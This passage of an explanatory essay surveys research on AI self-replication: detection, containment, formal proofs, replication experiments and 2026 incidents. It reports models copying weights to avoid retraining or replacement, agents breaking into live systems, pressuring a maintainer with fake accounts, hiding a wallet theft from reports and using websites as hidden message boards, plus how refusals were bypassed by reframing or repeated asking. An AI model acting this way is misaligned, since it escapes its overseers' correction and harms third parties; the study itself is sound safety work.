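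Developers can keep a separate record of which copies are permitted. A company could register approved models and machines and treat any copy outside the register as a breach, so a program could check whether a copy is allowed. Harm also depends on permission (a surgeon and a mugger may make the same cut, but only the surgeon has consent), but it depends on consequences too, and no register could list those in advance. I think a register would settle most cases of copying, though some would remain doubtful. Retraining or compressing a model changes its file, and a small model trained on a large one's answers may share none of its weights. An agent might also trick an employee into approving a copy.

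Russell wanted something like a register for open-source systems as well, with every copy required to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he says in the same statement that safeguards are trivially easy to remove from open models, and anyone who can remove them can presumably remove the shutdown code too.

Self-replication meets the second criterion less well, because a copy that only answers questions about gardening injures nobody. The World Economic Forum article justifies the line because copying undermines human control and can amplify harm, which makes it a danger, like drunk driving, more than an injury. Russell accepts that a system can therefore meet all the requirements and still do harm, so they are necessary for safety but not sufficient. Copying is easier to define than harm partly because a ban on copying covers much less.

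### Copying leaves traces

A copy of an AI needs storage, data transfer and processor time, which all leave evidence, but harm can occur without leaving any. Russell gives the example of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use every day and that gradually make their users more hostile to China, which raises the chance of a nuclear war. No log would record the damage, and people would dispute whether it had happened.

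Anthropic's 2026 search of its transcripts shows how much easier it is to look for a trace than for a harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company found three of these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

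The first scan could cover so many records because a program can recognise a network address. Harmful acts have no comparable marker, so identifying them took a second stage and a language model's judgement. But traces help only if somebody checks them quickly, and the record of the January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. In that time, a replicator that doubled every three days could have doubled sixty times, except that it would have run out of machines long before then.

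Some copies would also be hard to distinguish from normal computer activity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which roughly means AI agents running inside a company without its control. Such agents would not need to send any weights outside the company. They would use machines where weights are routinely moved, and the warning sign would be a few processors doing work that nobody had ordered.

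People may agree that an incident took place but disagree about what it means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, a claim it later walked back. People could have a similar argument about an unauthorised copy, with one side blaming the model and the other its operators. But both sides could see the copy, and they could switch it off before agreeing on what was to blame.

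### People who disagree about harm may agree about copying

Russell argues that every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control, so states should be able to agree on rules, as they did on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Agreement among researchers is some evidence for this. According to Gu, Russell traces the red lines to meetings between AI researchers from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of those meetings, puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or proofs. A ban on copying can also avoid disputes over what counts as defamation or discrimination, on which national laws differ and which a ban on harmful AI would have to settle.

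The agreement so far is mostly among people who already worry about AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a session at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify risks that nobody should ever permit. They came from governments, AI companies and universities, but attending such a session doesn't commit a government to anything.

Permission causes more trouble between governments than inside one company. If the rule forbids only unauthorised copying, each government can sign it and then authorise its own replicators. An army that releases an AI worm into an enemy's network has authorised the copying, but the enemy has not. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) adds that outsiders should be able to verify limits on AI and governments should be able to enforce them, but no state can easily count the models running in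 another state's data centres. Signatures are also weak evidence that governments agree on what a rule forbids, since nearly everyone would sign a statement that AI should do no harm. Stronger evidence would be inspectors from rival countries reaching the same verdict on the same case, as they probably would for an unregistered copy on a stranger's server.

### A benign AI needs no wall

Many writers on superintelligence would accept much of this about present systems but still put their effort into making AI that has no wish to do harm. A barrier may one day have to contain an AI cleverer than the people who built the barrier. An AI with no wish to do harm does not need one, because even if its weights escaped and a thousand copies ran around the world, all of them would be well-behaved.

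Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that capability control is a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people will eventually have to get an AI's motives right unless they intend to confine it forever. Yampolskiy reports general agreement on this point and adds that developers probably have to build in good motives during design, because they cannot add them after deployment.

Several older arguments and experiments explain the pessimism about confining an AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought that the prisoner, given years of their own time, would come up with helpful-sounding advice that also happened to set them free. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that merely observing a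 confined AI lets information out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who acted as its guards. The first two volunteers had been sure they would not release it, but both did. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so it is hard to know how much they prove.

Containment can also fail by accident. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. They believed this themselves, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

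Comparisons with older industries are open to a similar objection, since an AI might search for a way round its safeguards and a nuclear reactor does not. The OECD likens behavioural red lines to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns and plane crashes, and Russell makes much the same comparison. At the same Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that general AI is different, that the methods of the past fifty years will not be enough, and that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems.

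Relying on an AI's good motives is difficult because someone has to find out what its motives are. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its purposes, and stops when it is strong enough. An AI clever enough to persuade a guard to let it out is probably also clever enough to pass a test of its motives. Superior intelligence therefore weakens both containment and reliance on good motives, and it does not obviously weaken containment more.

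Preventing copies is also a more modest aim than the confinement that Vinge and Chalmers had in mind, which fails if even an idea gets out. If an AI persuades a guard to copy it, the guard must still take out a very large file and find machines to run it, which gives other people a chance to notice. This advantage would shrink if the AI could describe a capable successor in a few pages and persuade someone to build it.

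Even a benign AI needs some containment, because anyone who steals its weights can train the good motives out of it.

Yampolskiy does not offer motivation as the answer either, and holds that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is at stake. Both strategies fail by that standard, so there is little point in comparing them. The same paper makes a more useful point, that humanity may get only one attempt at controlling a self-improving superintelligence but several at controlling lesser systems. Containing the lesser systems, even temporarily, makes the later attempts possible.

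### How well can anyone show that an AI is benign?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments that existing models will not cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means having aims or habits that their developers did not intend. One of its eight claims is that these models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, a review of how the company trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all miss the same problem, and a model that recognises when it is being tested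 might evade more than one of them. The report lists such awareness among its limitations.

Several of the other claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned. For these, Anthropic relies on securing the weights, confining models during training and monitoring what they do, so the case that the models are safe depends partly on the company's ability to contain them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that the overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

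METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less weight to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the public's main protection at present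 is the models' limited ability, and that protection shrinks with each more capable model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the British AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A model's ability to identify harm is therefore poor evidence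 that it will avoid causing it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. It has since changed that practice, and turning off a connection is far simpler than changing a model's disposition.

Developers can nevertheless reduce bad behaviour that they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers ten failures to work on, among them deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and power seeking. The models to be improved were small, with between 2 and 7 billion weights. For each failure the agents had three to five tests, and each test produced a score for the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

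(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that did nothing for one test scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents did better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, about 2,400 training examples brought the early version to 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version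 Anthropic released.

These results are encouraging about failures that somebody has already identified. Chen and colleagues say that their tests are an imperfect proxy for behaviour in real use, and that the agents cannot work on a failure nobody knows about. Some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which makes each experiment slow. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and they did not try hard to avoid detection. More generally, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test.

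Self-replication was not among the ten failures, but it would be easy to add because a test can check whether a copy exists. Copying is clearly defined, which makes it easier both to forbid and to train against.

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want guarantees stronger than any test can give. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that AI systems should run only with a mathematical proof that they meet requirements set by humans. Powerful AI could write the program and the proof. People would not have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Proof is also their answer to the argument from superior intelligence, since no AI, however clever, can do what is provably impossible.

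David Dalrymple and co-authors, Russell and Tegmark among them, set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee need not be absolute. If W is the world model and S the specification, the verifier might show that

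P(S holds, according to W) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is some very small probability of failure. The words "according to W" matter a great deal, since an error in the world model can make the real probability quite different.

Andrew Dickson builds a criticism on this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would need a model of what it does inside a human body. Biologists have no model nearly complete enough, which is why drug companies run clinical trials. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine's design does not show that the actual machine matches the design, or that nobody has tampered with it. AI that is better at finding proofs would not remove these objections, because the knowledge needed to build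 the model would still be missing.

The criticism is much more damaging to a proof of harmlessness than to a proof that an AI cannot send out its weights, because the first needs a model of the world that includes the AI's readers, while the second needs a model only of the machine and its connections. Even that smaller model can be wrong. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to alter by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip, an effect known as Rowhammer. Any proof that assumed the memory would keep its contents did not hold for those machines. Manufacturers have since added countermeasures, but researchers have found ways round several of them.

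## Can present AI systems copy themselves, and do they try?

Some AI models that anyone can download can already copy themselves onto another computer if it is easy to break into and powerful enough to run them. It is much less clear whether an AI would do this without being told to, because most of the evidence comes from staged situations in which experimenters gave the AI a reason to leave.

An AI that spreads by breaking in has to find a machine, enter it, copy its files there and start them. Experimenters can do any of these steps in advance. The studies differ mainly in how many steps the AI had to do itself, so their success rates are hard to compare. For example, an AI that starts inside the target and succeeds 70 per cent of the time may have completed fewer steps than one that starts outside and succeeds 33 per cent of the time.

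### Copying with access already arranged

The first studies to draw wide attention came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues reported that agents built on two open-weight models made separate, running copies of themselves. An agent using Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in five of ten attempts, and one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine of ten. Each agent was already running on a computer with the necessary software and did not have to find or gain access to another one. It had to identify its own files, copy them elsewhere on the same computer and start the copy, which took roughly thirty steps. Critics called this little more than copying a working program from one folder to another. That is a fair description of the task, though the agents planned the steps themselves and recovered from errors.

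In March 2025 the same group asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves, without explaining how, and gave each system ten attempts. Eleven succeeded. The smallest successful model had 14 billion weights, and larger models generally succeeded more often. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported no such success with their own models, but they had not set the same task. Air and colleagues cite the Fudan work's 70 per cent success rate for a model with 32 billion weights as evidence that even a simple harness is enough once an agent has direct access to the target.

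The AI Security Institute tested the parts of replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's machines, installing them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines, and covers these with 86 tasks in 20 families. No model could do everything. The models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but much worse at installing copies and keeping them running. One of the harder tasks tested whether an agent could place a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and whether that copy could then do the same.

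Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The measure was *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts therefore scores 52 per cent. This measure suits a replicator that can fail nine times unnoticed, but the success rate per attempt, *p*, is more relevant if defenders would catch the replicator after its first mistake.

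The institute also cautioned that a model might pass every component test and still fail to replicate, because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time completes all ten only about a third of the time. These results are now old, and Air and colleagues report that success in the institute's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

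### Adding the break-in

Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research had the AI do the whole job in one run. They set up two isolated compartments on a server to stand in for two computers. One held the agent and the other a website with a single planted weakness. They named the target in the agent's instructions and told the agent to break in and install a full working copy. The target had suitable processors and enough disk space. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request from the agent.

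The table gives Air and colleagues' results for the first target. The closed Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of their own.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
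| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
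| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The headline figures leave out refusals, which is reasonable for a measure of capability but makes the models look more reliable than they were. The samples are also small, so 29 successes in 36 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

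Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in every run, but it transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 and ended with a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, transferred the weights in all 35, and ended with a working copy in 29. It was better at moving a very large file and getting difficult software to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks. The website was so easy to break into that the test could not have shown much improvement at that step.

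The same breakdown shows why a model with 27 billion weights did better than one with 122 billion. The open-weight models divided the job between two agents, because a single agent might run out of room in its working memory. The first agent broke in and then had to start a second to do the copying. The larger model gained control in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. The smaller, newer model started it in 27 of 28, and then transferred the weights every time. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after this handover to overfull memory and transfers that timed out. A better harness could probably prevent many of these without improving the model.

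Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, set a harder test of breaking in. Their isolated network had 33 machines, among them Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. Each had weaknesses of a kind common in real company networks, and the worm had no list of them. It ran by itself for seven days in each of 15 experiments. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. (The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network. That percentage matches 23.1 out of 31.3, while 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent.)

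Not all of those 20.4 machines held a complete replica. Where the worm found a suitable graphics processor, it installed a copy of its language model. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a compromised machine that had the model. Such an installation can keep attacking other machines, but it stops working if defenders cut it off from every copy of the model. The 61.8 per cent figure therefore measures how far the worm spread and overstates the number of independent copies.

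The worm's model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and Guan and colleagues credit the harness for much of the worm's success. The harness split an attack into phases and questioned the model from several angles before choosing an action. It also recorded discoveries and supplied technical information that a small model is unlikely to have learned. Earlier researchers, using other harnesses, had concluded that models of this size were too weak for such work.

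### Copies that make more copies

Air and colleagues tested whether replication could continue past the first copy by having copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B try to copy themselves. They saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, then restarted it many times from that state and had the copy attack a new target. Excluding refusals, these second-generation agents produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs, and their own copies did so in 6 of 94.

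Each of these rates assumes that the previous copy worked. If a single agent had one attempt at each stage, the chance of getting through all three would be

9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 930. A real replicator would not have to stop after one failure, so its prospects would be much better than this, but a chain of one-shot attempts would nearly always break.

Air and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.6-27B to complete such a chain without saved states. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first machine one set of instructions. It broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the instructions and started the new agent, which did the same to the third machine. The agent there then copied itself to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness, and the instructions contained no attack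 code. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. The last copy was working and could have continued.

The setup made that run easier for the AI. Every machine had a data-centre processor that could hold the model, and a label on each machine pointed to the next target, so no agent had to search the internet for one. A single chain is also weak evidence of how often one would succeed. But the run does show that an AI with fewer than 30 billion weights can make copies that make further copies, each with its own weights, over an ordinary internet connection.

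The Toronto worm lasted for more generations, reaching seven in its longest line of descent and averaging 5.1 per run. Repeated copying did not degrade it, because a digital copy of the weights is exact. The text that accompanies the weights can change, however. Zhou and Freeman let small models leave notes for later copies about how they had solved problems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The later copies had the same weights as the first but started with better instructions.

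### Smaller models and cheaper machines

To test whether a model can run without data-centre processors, Zhou and Freeman bought fifteen Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, so they split the model among the boxes. Each box did part of the calculation and passed the result along. Together they produced 0.39 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a second.

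At that speed, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts the time for such a cluster to set up one new installation at 71 to 150 hours, which fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman suggest. According to the article, two million such devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors. A criminal could rent that much computing power, but the owner of the rented machines could switch them off.

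The researchers had divided up the model and installed it on the television boxes themselves, so that experiment showed that the hardware can run a model, but not that a model can spread. A separate experiment tested spreading on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers placed a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that it reached seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

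GLM-5.2 directed the copying in these trials but did not copy itself. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the imitation devices were too small to run it, so it stayed on a separate server. It installed a model with 8 billion weights, according to the Chinese account. If someone had switched off the server, each of the eight devices would have had only a small model, and small models could not complete the process alone. The devices also had a connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their admission: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

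Saxton put a very small model, with 1 billion weights, on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model that small would fit on almost any computer, but it would be unlikely to repair a failed installation.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate, though they call this estimate rough. According to Huxiu, it is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability into one score. The scores of open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion weights have risen by about 13.7 points a year, and the forecast extends that trend to GLM-5.2's score. The index does not measure success at copying, so a small model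 might match GLM-5.2's score and still fail on the eight devices, perhaps because it loses track of long tasks. It might also succeed at a lower score with a better harness.

In early December 2026 the forecast's deadline was still a few weeks away. Part of what it describes had happened before Zhou and Freeman made it. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below their limit of 30 billion weights, was copying itself in May, though on data-centre machines, with standard software and a target chosen for the agent. The forecast remains open for household devices. To settle it, someone would have to show a small model running on such devices and spreading from them, with no larger model directing it from elsewhere. A high score on the index would not be enough.

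### How much do the objections explain away?

Critics of the Anthropic study objected mainly to its conditions. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even so had not demonstrated self-replication. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

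Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that did the work did not copy its own weights. The same is true of the most impressive result in the Palisade study, Opus 4.6's 81 per cent. That result shows how well a strong agent can install another model's weights, which helps predict what an equally strong open-weight model might later do with its own. The Qwen results are lower, but those models copied their own weights, so theirs are the results to cite as evidence that present systems copy themselves.

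A more general problem is that the weaknesses were planted. Air and colleagues say each target had one simple flaw, and that getting from the website to the machine underneath was easier than usual. They think a replicator in the wild would mainly struggle to find servers that have suitable processors, are reachable, and have flaws that current models can exploit. They did not test that search. Guan and colleagues used more realistic flaws, but they made sure every machine had some. A worm that reaches 62 per cent of such a network would reach a smaller share of a network where most machines are up to date.

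Other tests suggest that open-weight models can sometimes handle harder targets. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security research firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The model never completed the other ten, so a replicator built on it would depend on finding easy targets.

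The targets in the Palisade tests had no defender opposing the AI, no intrusion detection, no limit on the rate of requests and none of the firewalls that commonly protect websites, so the success rates are too high as estimates for a well-run company. But the researchers also held back in ways that a criminal would not. Air and colleagues did not tune their harness or retrain any model for replication, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped their worm to hide. The published rates are therefore neither a clear upper limit nor a clear lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and 33 per cent is not the chance that a particular server will be compromised.

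Another objection is that replication alone is not a meaningful threshold, because anyone could pack a language model into a conventional computer worm, which would copy the model from machine to machine without the model doing anything. On this view, the important question is whether the AI makes the worm better at spreading.

The 2026 studies give evidence that AI adds something ordinary worms lack, mostly an ability to cope with unfamiliar machines. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them was enough to interrupt it. The Toronto worm devised a separate attack for each machine. It also read published security notices as it ran, which let it exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after its model's training ended. In the Palisade study, the copying agents chose among several ways of transferring the weights and set up their copies differently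 from run to run. Zhou and Freeman's nine types of hardware posed a similar problem, because an installation script for one type tends to fail on another, and a model that reads the error messages can adjust.

The explicit orders matter a great deal if the worry is that an AI will copy itself unprompted, but little if the worry is crime, which the experts who spoke to Live Science consider a bigger concern than an AI that goes out of control on its own.

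### Do AI systems copy themselves without an order?

To find out whether an AI tries to copy itself, experimenters have to make copying possible without asking for it, then see whether the AI does it. The results depend strongly on how much the situation encourages copying.

The strongest encouragement to leave came in a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues report that the model then took an opportunity to send its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control conditions. The model could evidently form a plan to leave and act on it, but it almost never did so without the belief that it would be retrained this way if it stayed.

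In the same year, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an external server after learning that they would be replaced. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test at Fudan. They left a file on the machine with a notice that the old version of the system would be permanently shut down because of the risk of self-replication. In some runs the AI copied itself to a safer place without being instructed to.

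A sceptic can fairly say that these scenarios resemble a familiar story in which a machine learns it will be shut down and finds a way to escape. That story appears many times in human writing, and a model trained on such writing may simply be continuing it. A notice that mentions self-replication even supplies the idea. The behaviour should therefore be expected less often in ordinary use, where such notices are rare. This is less reassuring about the consequences, because an AI that copies itself while acting out a story still produces a working copy.

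In a setting closer to ordinary work, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents control of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed together to run programs, and put them under operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models attempted to replicate. This is probably the most relevant propensity result for businesses, which do give agents such control. It is also the hardest to interpret, because starting more copies is a normal response to heavy demand in a cluster, and the copies remain on machines that the operator can switch off. An agent that starts too many has used resources without permission, which is a real fault but does not show that it wants to survive or escape.

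In contrast to these results, Air and colleagues also report that the AI Security Institute saw no model spontaneously attempt to replicate in its evaluations, even as measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent. But an evaluation is a weak test of inclination if the model would gain nothing by copying itself, as when its task is short and nothing threatens its existence.

Longer tasks could change this. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal if somebody switches it off. A backup copy would help it keep running. The argument has little force for an agent that answers one question and stops, but more for one that works towards a goal for weeks. Air and colleagues note that AI companies are deliberately training models to work longer and more independently, and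 cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. It is still a prediction that such training will make models tend to copy themselves. Developers might equally train them not to, and the 2024 tests used models that are now several generations old.

### Refusals

Models in the Palisade study could also refuse, which gives some evidence of how willing they are to copy themselves when told to. Refusal rates on the first target ranged from zero, for Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to 62 per cent, for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. GPT models refused more often with each release, from 6 per cent for GPT-5 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.4, while the rate for Claude models rose from zero to 14 per cent and then fell to 10.

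Refusals varied even within a single model. With the same weights, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 327 of 421 against the third. The researchers used 22 versions of the instructions, some of which presented the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation, and found that changing the description in this way could get round a refusal.

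Asking repeatedly also helps to get past refusals. If a model refuses 62 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.62^5, or about 9 per cent, so someone who keeps asking will usually get it to agree. The attempts are not really independent, because some wordings work better than others, but that only makes it easier for someone who can vary the wording.

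When the Qwen models refused, they typically objected to the break-in as "unauthorized access", which does not show any reluctance to copy themselves. A model might refuse to attack a stranger's server but readily install itself on one that its user had rented, and the number of copies would be the same. To measure an aversion to copying, an experimenter would have to remove the break-in and ask for an unauthorised copy on a machine the agent may legitimately use.

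### Outside the laboratory

In 2026, models have broken into other people's live systems without being asked to. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data but instead entered the systems that held it and took non-public records. It also describes a model that had no funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes further attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico.

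These incidents weaken the objection that AI agents only get into machines that researchers have prepared for them. They are evidence that agents can find and enter other machines, which is the first half of replication. To copy themselves, these closed models would first have had to obtain their own weights. They also don't seem to have been trying to replicate. They took a forbidden shortcut to finish a task, and copying themselves would not have helped them finish it.

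Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that agents had turned outside websites into hidden message boards, and that researchers had found at least twelve more sites. Agents can use a message board to pass instructions and notes to other agents, but this does not copy the model. Such notes still matter because the ones in Zhou and Freeman's experiment were enough to raise later copies' success considerably.

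It is hard to know whether any AI has copied itself onto a stranger's machine outside a test, because a replicator that worked well might go unnoticed. A company can search the records of its own closed models for attempts, as Anthropic did for break-ins. Nobody holds such records for all the copies of an open-weight model, and the models that have copied their own weights in tests were open-weight.

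## How can copying be limited?

An AI that copies itself has to transfer its weights to another machine that can run them. Defenders can stop the weights from leaving the original machine, make them unusable elsewhere, or prevent the copy from getting a machine to run on. Most of the early literature is about the first kind of defense and was written before any AI was worth copying.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

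In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who gives private data to a program somebody else wrote. The program can injure the customer by doing its job badly or by secretly passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but thought technical safeguards might stop leaks. Russell's judgement about harm and copying is similar. Lampson also noted that bad work gives the customer evidence in the form of wrong answers, while a leak usually leaves no sign. An AI's weights are a partial exception, because so much data is hard to move unnoticed.

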